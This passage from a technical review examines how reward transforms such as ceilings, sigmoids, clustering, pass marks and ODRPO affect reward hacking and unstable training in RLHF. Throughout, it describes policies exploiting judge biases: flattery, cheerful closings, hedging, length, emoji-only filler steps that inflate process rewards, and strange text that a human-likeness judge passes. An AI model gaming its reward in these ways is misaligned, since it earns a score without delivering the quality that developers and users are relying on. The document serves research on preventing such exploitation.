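A fixed ceiling helped. In runs of two passes over the data, Fu and colleagues limited the reward to min(r, c), with c = 5 in one run. Lower ceilings reduced the judge's scores and raised the win rate. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. Running clipping probably failed because its limits move, so a policy that exploits the judge can push the ceiling upwards.

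A single reference response worked about as well as ten, but the plain sigmoid σ(r), which uses no reference, did much worse. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so without a reference, the scores for a prompt can fall on a flat part of the curve, where improving a response barely increases the reward.

A bounded reward can still fail if the curve has the wrong shape. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid shifted three points to the right, which rises slowly at first and then levels off abruptly. The policy improved slowly early on and later began to exploit the reward model. When they trained for a second pass, the win rate with min–max scaling also fell, while PAR's stayed high.

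### A steadier critic or fewer exploitable differences?

PPO's critic, like DQN, minimises squared prediction errors, so the reason for clipping Atari rewards applies to it too. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was much more stable with PAR than with unshaped scores. They also prove that if every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is a million, so the theorem guarantees very little. PAR's own reward lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25.

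Min–max scaling performed almost as well as PAR over one pass, which also suggests that removing exploitable differences wasn't the main benefit. Min–max scaling is linear at any given moment, so it doesn't shrink spurious gaps relative to real ones. However, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation is also linear, and the policy trained on that reward broke down.

The size of the rewards may explain the difference. The full range of many scores is several times their standard deviation, so min–max scaling leaves smaller gaps between rewards than dividing by the standard deviation does. Under PPO, smaller gaps give the KL penalty more relative weight. PAR also shrinks the gaps, because the sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4. The KL coefficient was 0.005 throughout the main comparison, so part of the benefit may have come from a stronger effective KL penalty, which a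 developer could also get by raising the coefficient.

Wang and colleagues addressed this objection by training a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at several KL coefficients and comparing models that had drifted equally far from the starting model. The log-sigmoid reward gave better win rates than raw scores for the same drift. When they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, it did better at every level of drift, while the models trained on raw scores got worse at high levels. A stronger KL penalty alone can't produce this result. The models used for evaluation were not used in training, although one of them was trained on the same preference data as the reward models.

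Results with other algorithms help separate the two explanations. Fu and colleagues trained four base models on another preference dataset, HH-RLHF. One of the algorithms they used was A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that also has a critic. GPT-5-nano judged the win rates. Two of the researchers also judged 200 response pairs from a PAR run, and their win rates for the trained policy were 70.0% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

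With A2C and unshaped scores, Gemma2-2B failed in two stages. The reward model's score first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is reward hacking. The score then dropped to about 1.7, and the win rate eventually fell to 40%. This second stage was a breakdown of training, since a policy that loses reward isn't exploiting the reward model. PAR prevented the breakdown and ended with a win rate of about 74%. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B broke down in a similar way with unshaped scores but not with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base stayed stable with either reward.

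GRPO has no critic, and none of its runs collapsed. PAR also helped less with GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B trained on unshaped scores, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the reward model's scores kept rising. With PAR, the win rate also fell as the scores rose, but it ended near 62%. The two Gemma models were mostly stable with either reward, and Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better without PAR (84% against 81%). On Llama, both GRPO runs did worse than direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on the preference pairs and reached about 74%.

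These results suggest that most of the large gains under PPO came from preventing unstable training, and that PAR has a smaller effect on reward hacking. The comparison is imperfect because GRPO's group normalisation undoes part of the compression. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that a reward term with strict limits can still dominate the advantages after normalisation.

### Bounds and heavy-tailed errors

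Bounds also have a theoretical justification. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. A judge's errors can make the scores heavy-tailed even if true quality isn't, and the policy can then get very high reward without being any better than the starting model.

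A numerical example shows how this is possible. Suppose the starting model's scores average 0 and exceed a large value x with probability 1/x³. A new policy behaves the same way, except that one in every 100 of its responses scores above 1,000. These responses raise the average score by at least 10. The starting model produces such responses once in a billion attempts, so the new policy's KL divergence from it is about 0.15.

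The policy can achieve the same gain with less divergence by producing rarer responses with higher scores. If it gives a response scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 attempts, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.002. Going further into the tail can bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the probability of a score above x were exp(−x), which is not heavy-tailed, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 in both cases.

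A ceiling of 5 removes this opportunity. If one response in 100 scores above 1,000, those responses now raise the average by at most about 0.05. More generally, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward for any reward between a and b:

gain ≤ (b − a) · √(KL/2).

If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the policy's divergence from the starting model is 0.02, the average reward can rise by at most 0.1. A larger rise would require the policy to produce high-scoring responses more often, which would move it further from the starting model.

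The limit has to apply to each response's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a sigmoid to the policy's *average* score wouldn't help, because the policy could still reach nearly the maximum through a few extreme responses while staying close to the starting model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) changes the penalty instead of the reward, replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of very rare responses. For a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, this rules out unlimited reward gains at a fixed divergence.

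Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If 1% of a policy's outputs were the highest-scoring sequence they found, the policy's divergence would be about 13, but its average reward would rise by only a few hundredths of a point. They couldn't search all possible sequences, so some with more extreme scores may exist.

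Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the failures in the PAR experiments. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit. Real policies get worse under strong optimisation, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent of quality. A judge's preference for long answers would be an error of this kind, and a ceiling may not stop it because it can do harm without extreme scores.

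Bounding rewards can do harm when extreme rewards reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. If its reward is bounded, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### Hacking below the ceiling

A transform's output depends only on the score, not on how the response earned it. In the earlier example, a judge adds 0.3 points for a cheerful closing sentence. If the other responses score 1.0, the cheerful ones score 1.3, which is below a ceiling of 2, so they keep the whole bonus. With β = 0.1, their share still rises from 5% to 51%.

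A sigmoid with the reference at 0 turns the scores of 1.0 and 1.3 into 0.731 and 0.786, a gap of 0.055, so the share of cheerful endings rises only to about 8%. But it shrinks a real improvement of 0.3 points by just as much. If the developer reduces β to 0.025 to restore the original effect of scores near the reference, the share rises to 32%.

A ceiling can increase the relative incentive to exploit the reward. With a ceiling of 2, a response of quality 1.5 that earns 0.5 points through flattery gets the same reward as an honest response of quality 2 or 3, so training does not favor the better response. If flattery is easier to learn than better answers, the policy will probably reach the ceiling through flattery.

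A bound can stop reward hacking only if it begins where the judge's scores stop tracking quality. Fu and colleagues looked for this point and found that the reward model's estimated preference for the trained policy over the starting one matched DeepSeek-V3's win rates fairly well up to about 0.8, but not beyond. At 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference, the sigmoid's slope is still 64% of its maximum, and the policy can earn up to 0.2 more by raising its score further. PAR therefore reduces the incentive to pursue unreliable scores but doesn't remove it.

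### Limits on step-by-step rewards

Limiting each reward doesn't limit the total when a response can receive many of them. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using a process reward model, which scores each step of a mathematical solution. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and added the step scores to a reward for a correct final answer. No step could score above 1, but the total had no such limit.

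The policy learned to add short steps after the real solution, each containing only a word or an emoji. Steps such as "nothing" still scored about 0.1, and one solution received a total reward of 146. Accuracy fell well below its level before training. In tests on artificial solutions, a fixed penalty per step or an adjustment for length could still favor repetition over the correct solution.

They tried two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero:

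min(score − η, 0).

With η = 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and a filler step that scores 0.1 gets −0.6. Adding filler steps therefore lowers the total reward.

Delta gives each step its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets no step reward. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.9. The later scores cancel, so the total equals the first step's score however many steps follow. Likewise, the rewards from any later step onwards, except the last, add up to that step's score.

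The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark when the model always chooses its most probable next word.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| With raw step scores, after one pass over the data | 11.16% |
| With normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.66% |
| With normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.36% |
| With Clip | 30.30% |
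| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Normalising the step scores only delayed the collapse, while Clip and Delta prevented it. The best combination beat the simple reward for a correct answer by only 0.86 percentage points. When the model sampled its answers at random, Clip alone did best, with 28.40% against 27.05% for the simple reward. Gao and colleagues then tested the combination on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. It beat the simple reward on every measure except one model's accuracy with its most probable answers.

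## Merging near-equal scores into grades

Most spurious gaps between scores survive clipping and S-shaped transforms, and GRPO can then enlarge them again. Merging close scores into one grade removes these gaps completely. Viswanathan and colleagues, who introduced the term oversensitivity, worked out when merging should help and tested it in training.

### How a judge that ranks well can be oversensitive

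Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a Wimbledon singles champion. "Serena Williams" and "Roger Federer" are equally correct, and "Ivan Lendl" is wrong. A reward model might score them 5.1, 4.2 and −2.0. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, so it would pass a test that compares right answers with wrong ones. But a policy trained on these scores would learn to answer "Serena Williams" more and more often without getting any better at the task.

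Viswanathan and colleagues split a judge's accuracy into two parts. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that, when one response is better than another, the judge gives it the higher score. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good responses get the same score, and oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Then

accuracy = specificity × (share of pairs that are equally good) + discriminative ability × (share of pairs that differ).

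Continuous scores almost never tie, so their specificity is close to zero if only exact ties count. Counting scores within some tolerance of each other as ties is fairer, but specificity can still be low. Suppose wrong answers have quality 0, right answers have quality 1, and the judge adds a bias to each score, drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. Wrong answers then score between −0.5 and 0.5 and right ones between 0.5 and 1.5, so right answers always rank above wrong ones. With a tolerance of 0.1, two equally good answers still count as different with probability (1 − 0.1)², or 81%. A tolerance of 0.5 lowers this to 25%, but it also treats 12.5% of right-wrong pairs as ties.

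### Where the cutoff falls

With a pass mark of 0.5, every right answer in this example passes and every wrong one fails, so discriminative ability and specificity are both 100%. The pass mark works because the bias never exceeds half the gap between the two quality levels.

A pass mark in another place does worse. Viswanathan and colleagues show that two equally good responses get different verdicts with probability

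max(0, 1/2 − 2·((τ − m)/s)²),

where τ is the pass mark, m is the average score at that level of quality, and s is the gap between the levels. If the pass mark is 0.7, a fifth of the right answers fail. Two right answers then get different verdicts 32% of the time, and a right answer beats a wrong one only 80% of the time. These disagreements are also larger than before. Two right answers differed by a third of a point on average under the raw scores, and now they differ by a full point whenever they differ at all.

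Real errors can exceed half the gap, so Viswanathan and colleagues repeated the analysis with normally distributed bias. The table applies their formulas to a judge whose bias has a standard deviation of half the gap. Raw scores count as tied if they differ by less than a tenth of the gap.

| | Raw scores | Pass mark halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Better response gets the higher reward | 90% | 71% |
| Better and worse response tie | 4% | 27% |
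| Better response gets the lower reward | 6% | 2.5% |
| Two equally good responses tie | 11% | 73% |

The pass mark misses more real differences but ranks fewer pairs the wrong way round. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of discriminative ability and specificity is higher with the halfway pass mark than with raw scores, for any size of bias and any tolerance smaller than the gap. However, that average weights the two measures equally, unlike the accuracy formula. With the numbers in the table, the pass mark is more accurate only if more than about 23% of the pairs are equally good. A group of responses from one policy to one easy prompt probably meets this condition, but a group with a wide range of quality may not. The proof also assumes only two levels of quality, so it does not cover the differences that a pass mark would erase among good answers.

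### A bias that the policy can learn

The proofs treat bias as random, but training makes the features that earn extra reward more common. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and still found systematic errors related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Scores also depended on the order of answers and on how closely a response matched the style of particular language models.

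Such errors can add up. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5, a plain wrong answer scores 0, and length, a confident tone and flattery each add 0.2 points. A wrong answer with all three features then scores 0.6 and passes. If the starting model seldom combines the three, its wrong answers almost always score below 0.5, so the pass mark looks reliable when checked against that model's responses.

The pass mark makes this harder to learn, because raw scores reward each feature separately, while pass/fail gives no reward for the first two alone. However, once a response has two of the features, adding the third raises the reward by a full point instead of 0.2. Random variation in the judge's scores also lets some responses with only two features pass, which gives training something to reinforce. A developer who measures the bias on the starting model's responses therefore can't assume that it will stay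 below half the gap.

With more grades, neighbouring levels are closer together, so a smaller bias is enough to lift a response into the next grade. Moving up one grade also adds a smaller share of the reward's range.

### Reward clustering

Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, Viswanathan and colleagues set the boundaries separately for each batch of responses. Their algorithm, *reward clustering*, works with an existing reward model and needs no further training of it:

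1. The reward model scores each response several times with *dropout*, which switches off a small random part of the network on each pass. The variance of these scores, σᵢ², serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty about response i.
2. For every pair of responses, the algorithm calculates the probability that their scores really lie within a distance Δ of each other. If μᵢ and μⱼ are the two estimated scores, d = μᵢ − μⱼ, s = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, this probability is Φ((Δ − d)/s) − Φ((−Δ − d)/s).
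3. Each response starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm merges the most similar clusters first. It uses *complete linkage*, which means that two clusters can merge only if every pair of responses in the result has a probability above a limit p*.
4. The algorithm sorts the clusters by average score and gives them consecutive whole numbers as rewards.

The eight Moon scores from the first section were 4.0, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8, 0.2, −0.1, −1.5 and −3.0. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 0.3, Δ is 1, and p* is 0.6. The probability for the equally good answers B and C, which are 0.4 apart, is 92%. For B and D, which are 0.8 apart, it is 68%, so all three can share a cluster. The excellent answer A stays separate because its probability with B is 17%. The half-right answers E and F merge because their probability is 95%, while G and H each form their own cluster. The rewards from A to H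 are then 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, which match the true qualities exactly.

Setting p* to 0.8 makes the result worse. B and D can no longer share a cluster, so C joins one of them and the other ends up a full grade away. A spurious gap of 0.4 then counts as much as A's real lead of 1.4 over B. Replacing scores with ranks also discards the size of every remaining gap, so an answer far ahead of the rest gains no more than one that is only just distinguishable from them.

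Clustering avoids the enlargement of small gaps described in the section on GRPO. A group with scores from 8.00 to 8.07 becomes a single cluster and has no effect on the policy. But if one response scores just above the cluster, it gets the largest advantage possible in its group, because all the others are tied below it.

In the experiments, each response went through the reward model four times with 2% dropout. The other settings depended on the reward model's scale. Δ was 10 for the two Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM, while p* was 0.6 for GRM and 0.8 for the rest. Viswanathan and colleagues chose these values using just 13 handwritten prompts. Clustering reduced GRPO's throughput from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute, which increased its running time by about 15%.

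Increasing the number of dropout passes from 3 to 12 barely changed the results on a benchmark. Perhaps the results depend mostly on the fixed distance Δ rather than the uncertainty estimate. Reward models usually train without dropout, and Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that switching it on later gives only an approximate measure of uncertainty. This measure also can't detect a bias that the model applies consistently. If every pass adds two points for flattery, the variance is small, and the bonus disappears only if Δ is large enough to cover it.

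### Prompts with several right answers

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested clustering without training a policy. They used the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, in which each prompt has at least one right answer and at least three wrong ones. They treated all the right answers to a prompt as equally good and all the wrong ones as equally bad. Two scores counted as the same if they differed by at most 10% of the spread for that prompt. Under the median split, a response passes if it scores above the prompt's median. Each cell in the table gives discriminative ability first and specificity second, in per cent.

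| Reward model | Raw scores | Median split | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

All four models were good at telling right answers from wrong ones but gave noticeably different scores to more than half of the pairs of equally good answers. Clustering raised the average of the two measures for every model. The Skywork models lost little discriminative ability, but GRM lost more than 14 points. Limiting the most extreme 20% of scores did little for three of the models and made GRM worse. Averaging the four dropout scores instead of clustering them didn't help either, so the improvement came from the merging.

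The median split had a lower average than the raw scores for all four models. The median divides the responses into equal halves, so it may not fall between the right and wrong ones. If a prompt has one right answer and five wrong ones, a median split must pass three responses, at least two of which are wrong. Even if the judge ranks the right answer first, the split separates it from only three of the five wrong ones and gives different verdicts to six of the ten pairs of wrong answers. The result is evidence against using the median as a pass mark, but it provides little evidence about a pass mark calibrated to lie between right and wrong.

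The benchmark's own accuracy measure was much less favorable to clustering, with accuracy falling from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. A model succeeds on a prompt only if every right answer scores above every wrong one, so it fails if clustering merges even one right answer with a wrong one. The drops show that this happened often. The test is stricter than training requires, though, since the policy can still learn from the other pairs when two answers in a group of eight are tied.

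### A planted preference for hedging

To find out whether clustering limits reward hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer prompts whose instructions a program can check, then made two kinds of preference pair from its responses. In most pairs, the responses had the same tone, and the preferred one followed the instructions. In the others, the responses were equally correct, and the preferred one hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". The hedging pairs made up 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for another.

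Policies trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, they hedged heavily, which made them less accurate. Asked a riddle about a place that is easy to get into and hard to get out of, the policy answered after 32 steps that it was a casino, or possibly a nightclub or a bar. After 112 steps, it was adding "possibly" to clause after clause. With 10% hedging pairs, performance also declined during training, but the hedging was less obviously excessive.

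With clustered rewards, the policies still learned to hedge somewhat, but they kept their accuracy. The answer to the riddle was the same at step 112 as at step 64. Clustering reduced the effect of a bias that the policy could learn, and such a bias is a harder test than the random bias in the proofs. Correctness outweighed hedging in the preference data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the bias is as large as a real difference in quality.

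Clipping gave good results with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping sacrifices the reward for correctness when the flaw carries more weight. To see how this could happen, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, hedging adds a bonus, and no response can score above 1. If the bonus is 0.3, a policy that always hedges gets 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, so being correct still adds 0.7. If the bonus is 0.8, a hedged wrong answer gets 0.8, and being correct adds only 0.2.

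### Training on real reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on the four reward models from the benchmark. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from sets of mathematics and instruction-following tasks, without the answers, and half came from real conversations with chatbots. The four reward models, two KL coefficients and three test benchmarks gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards, with three random seeds per setting. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and the difference was no more than one standard deviation in the other 14.

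The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, explain these counts. The table does not include ArmoRM. Before training, the model solved 47.2% of the problems.

| Reward model | KL coefficient | Raw scores | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0% | 49.6% |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1% | 47.8% |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5% | 45.9% |
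| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5% | 49.0% |

Clustering had a lower average in both settings with Skywork V2. The drop to 33.4% came from one failed run, in which the policy answered the worked examples in the prompts instead of the actual question. Viswanathan and colleagues report the same failure for clustered ArmoRM rewards with the lower KL coefficient. They also report it for policies trained on raw scores, so clustering isn't its only cause.

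The failed run also shows that "not significant" means little with three seeds. The standard deviation for that setting was 28.3 points, about what two runs near 50% and one near zero would produce. A single collapse can therefore lower the average by 18 points while increasing the spread so much that the drop doesn't count as a regression. A collapsed run doesn't explain the smaller decline, from 50.1% to 47.8%, although chance could.

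Clustering produced its clearest gain in the table with GRM at the lower KL coefficient. Training on the raw scores there made the model worse than it had been at the start, and clustering recovered most of that loss but not all of it. For all three reward models, raising the KL coefficient and keeping the raw scores gave better results than clustering the scores at the lower coefficient. Adding clustering at the higher coefficient improved results by at most 0.7 points.

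Some of the benefit may also come from slower training, since a group whose scores all merge into one cluster contributes no update. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that merging could slow learning and so reduce a policy's peak performance. They tested only one base model and one training algorithm, and reward clustering may help less under PPO, which doesn't enlarge small gaps within a group.

### A reference answer as the pass mark

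Another way to place a cutoff is to compare each response with a reference answer to the same prompt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, used this method to train a companionship chatbot based on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B. Empathetic replies are hard to score because the same reply may comfort one person and seem intrusive to another. The team therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies to each conversation and grade them from 1 to 5, and used those graded 3 as references. During training, the chatbot received a reward of 1 if a judge preferred its reply to the reference and 0 otherwise.

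The reference answer sets a separate pass mark for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it was necessary after experiments with WorldPM, a reward model that gives continuous scores. They removed prompts on which the policy already beat the reference consistently, since these would mostly have produced groups in which every response got the same reward.

Zhang and colleagues also used a pass/fail reward for sounding human. At first, they used leading general-purpose models to judge whether a person or a machine had written a sentence, and rewarded the policy when the verdict was "human". The reward kept rising while the policy produced strange text that was wrongly judged to be human. The yes/no reward did not prevent this because the judge's errors were large enough to make bad responses pass.

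To fix this, they kept the yes/no reward but trained their own judge on text by people and by language models. When they trained it only on single sentences, it learned to recognise a human style, and the chatbot's replies sounded natural but didn't fit the conversation. They then trained it on whole dialogues, including some in which they had swapped the user's last message with one from another dialogue, so that style alone wasn't enough to identify a human reply. The finished chatbot did much better than its base model in their tests of empathy. Since the judge, the data and the reward all differed from ordinary training, we can't tell from this result how much the pass/fail form contributed.

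### ODRPO: one pass mark for every grade

Many prompted judges already return grades, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) kept these grades but changed how the training algorithm uses them, because they were concerned that judges grade inconsistently. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B rate eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 16 times per response, and measured how well the 16 rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 0 if there is no agreement and 1 if the rankings are identical. The median was 0.614, well below the 0.9 they think stable training needs. In extreme cases, the same response could get a 2 on one reading and a 10 on another.

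Some of this disagreement may be harmless. If the eight responses are almost equally good, there is no correct ranking to agree on, and even a careful judge would produce a low W. But under GRPO, an occasional rating that is wrong by several points can distort the advantages of a whole group, as the extreme score did in the earlier Moon example. Suppose the correct grades are 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7 and 7. The best response's advantage is then 2.87 higher than that of a response graded 7. If the judge mistakenly gives the last response a 1, the standard deviation more than triples, and the difference in advantage between the 9 and the remaining 7s shrinks to 0.86.

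ODRPO avoids this by turning a grade from 1 to K into K yes/no questions: is the grade at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to K? The answers, as ones and zeros, add up to the original grade. The algorithm then normalises each question separately within the group and adds the results:

advantage of response i = Σₖ wₖ · (rᵢₖ − mean of question k) / (standard deviation of question k),

where rᵢₖ is 1 if response i reaches grade k, and wₖ is an optional weight. Questions that every response in the group passes or fails contribute nothing.

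In the example, the mistaken 1 changes the answers only to the questions from "at least 2" to "at least 7". The 9 and the 7s pass all of these, so they differ only on the questions about grades 8 and 9, where nothing has changed. The difference in advantage between them is 5.02 with or without the mistake. (The numbers are larger than in GRPO because they are sums over several questions. Patel and colleagues rescale them over the whole batch afterwards.)

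The mistaken rating still hurts the response that received it. Under GRPO, that response ends up three times as far below the 7s as the 9 is above them. Under unweighted ODRPO, the ratio is 3.6, because the misrated response is the only one to fail six questions, and a lone failure gets a large negative advantage. Patel and colleagues lower the ratio to 1.8 with *Gini weights*, which favor questions that about half the group passes and give somewhat more weight to higher grades. A variant called *Gini-Median* further reduces the weight of questions below the group's median grade.

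ODRPO doesn't merge neighbouring grades, so it doesn't correct a spurious lead of one grade. If seven responses get an 8 and one gets a 9, only one question separates them. Without weights, the response with the 9 gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as under GRPO.

There is also a theoretical argument for the method. Patel and colleagues show that with three or more grades, GRPO's average updates needn't follow the slope of any single function, so training has no fixed quantity to maximise. Normalising each question separately restores one. For large groups without weights, it is

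(2/π) · Σₘ Δₘ · arcsin(√Pₘ),

where Pₘ is the probability that a response reaches grade m and Δₘ is the distance between that grade and the one below. The curve is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising the share of responses that reach a grade from 1% to 2% therefore counts about four times as much as raising it from 49% to 50%. This encourages the policy to reach rare high grades, but it also gives extra weight to high grades that the judge awards by mistake. The guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, as Patel and colleagues note that rescaling over the batch and Gini-Median weights both break it.

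The ODRPO experiments used two Qwen models trained on UltraFeedback prompts, with eight responses per prompt and one rating from 1 to 10 for each response. They compared ODRPO with GRPO and MaxRL, a related algorithm that divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. The table shows the results with Gini-Median weights. FACTS tests whether answers are faithful to a document, AlpacaEval gives the length-controlled win rate against the starting model, and IFEval measures instruction following.

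| Model and baseline | FACTS | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 19.0% → 20.0% | 56.9% → 58.1% | 64.8% → 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 14.2% → 16.3% | 53.2% → 57.2% | 66.1% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 12.2% → 13.0% | 55.3% → 56.4% | 65.2% → 65.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 11.7% → 13.3% | 55.3% → 56.0% | 64.3% → 66.4% |

Ten of the twelve results improved, one stayed the same and one got worse. Most changes are only one or two percentage points, and the comparison includes no measure of variation between runs. The choice of weights matters about as much as the method. On Qwen2.5-7B, unweighted ODRPO scored 59.3% on AlpacaEval, higher than both weighted versions, but it scored slightly below ordinary GRPO on IFEval. The GRPO baseline's training reward on that model crashed partway through the run, which did not happen with the weighted ODRPO versions, so some of the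 improvement may come from avoiding one unstable run.

Another experiment suggests that ODRPO's advantage doesn't come only from handling noisy ratings. Patel and colleagues had the judge rate each response up to 32 times and used the most common grade, which should remove much of the random error. MaxRL still reached at most 54.6% on AlpacaEval, with 16 ratings per response. ODRPO scored 57.2% with a single rating (using Gini-Median weights) and 59.8% with 32. If ODRPO were only better at resisting random errors, its lead should have shrunk as the ratings became more reliable. Part of the gain may come from how ODRPO changes the weight of each step on the grading scale.

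Repeated ratings and separate normalisation can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. If a judge always gives long answers one extra grade, all 32 ratings will include that extra grade, and a long answer will pass one more of ODRPO's questions than an equally good short one.

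## Why a policy can still climb a pass/fail reward

A policy can gain from small changes, real or spurious, under a pass/fail reward because training changes how often the policy produces each response. Suppose a judge passes every response that scores at least 7. Raising one response's score from 6.1 to 6.4, or from 7.2 to 7.5, earns nothing. But the policy can earn more on average by producing passing responses more often, and the share of responses that pass can rise by any amount, however small.

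### From single verdicts to the pass rate

When the reward is 0 or 1, the average reward equals the probability of success, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. This probability is the *expected pass rate*, p. For a prompt x it is the total probability of all the responses that pass:

p(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x), summed over the passing responses y,

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. A language model's probability for a response is a product of probabilities for single tokens, and these change smoothly with θ. The sum therefore changes smoothly too, although each verdict is a step. Its gradient is the policy gradient from the first section, with the verdict as the reward:

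∇p = E[ verdict · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ].

This formula differentiates the policy but not the judge, so a judge whose verdict jumps from 0 to 1 causes no difficulty.

For example, suppose a policy ends a share s of its responses with a cheerful sentence, and training can change only s. If 58% of responses with the sentence pass and 50% of those without it do, the pass rate is 0.50 + 0.08·s. Increasing s therefore raises the pass rate, even if the answers themselves stay the same.

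Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, work out what GRPO does with such verdicts. With many samples, its average update on a prompt is

√(p(1 − p)) · (average ∇ log π of passing responses − average ∇ log π of failing responses).

The update makes the policy more likely to produce whatever is more common among passes than among fails. The verdicts are the only information about quality in the formula, so the update could reinforce either correct reasoning or a cheerful ending.

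The pass rate that training raises is the judge's, which can differ from the share of good responses. Let g be the share of good responses, a the share of good responses that the judge passes, and b the share of bad ones that it passes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives an equivalent form of

p = g·a + (1 − g)·b.

With g = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the judge passes 55% of responses. If the policy then adopts a style that doubles b to 0.4, the pass rate rises to 65% without a single additional good answer. (Such a rise can be sudden, as the next section describes.)

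### What each algorithm maximises

Training algorithms differ in how they weight the verdicts before updating the policy. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht show that with pass/fail rewards, several common algorithms climb an increasing function of each prompt's pass rate, averaged over prompts.

REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, follows ∇p, the gradient of the pass rate p. Rejection sampling draws several responses and trains on those that pass. Averaging over only the passing responses divides ∇p by p, which gives the gradient of log p. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a 0/1 reward. It therefore climbs 2·arcsin(√p), the function whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which also appeared in the analysis of ODRPO.

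The table shows how much each algorithm values a small rise in the pass rate, depending on where the pass rate starts.

| Algorithm | Function it climbs | Slope | At 2% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin(√p) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 7.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 1/p | 50 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

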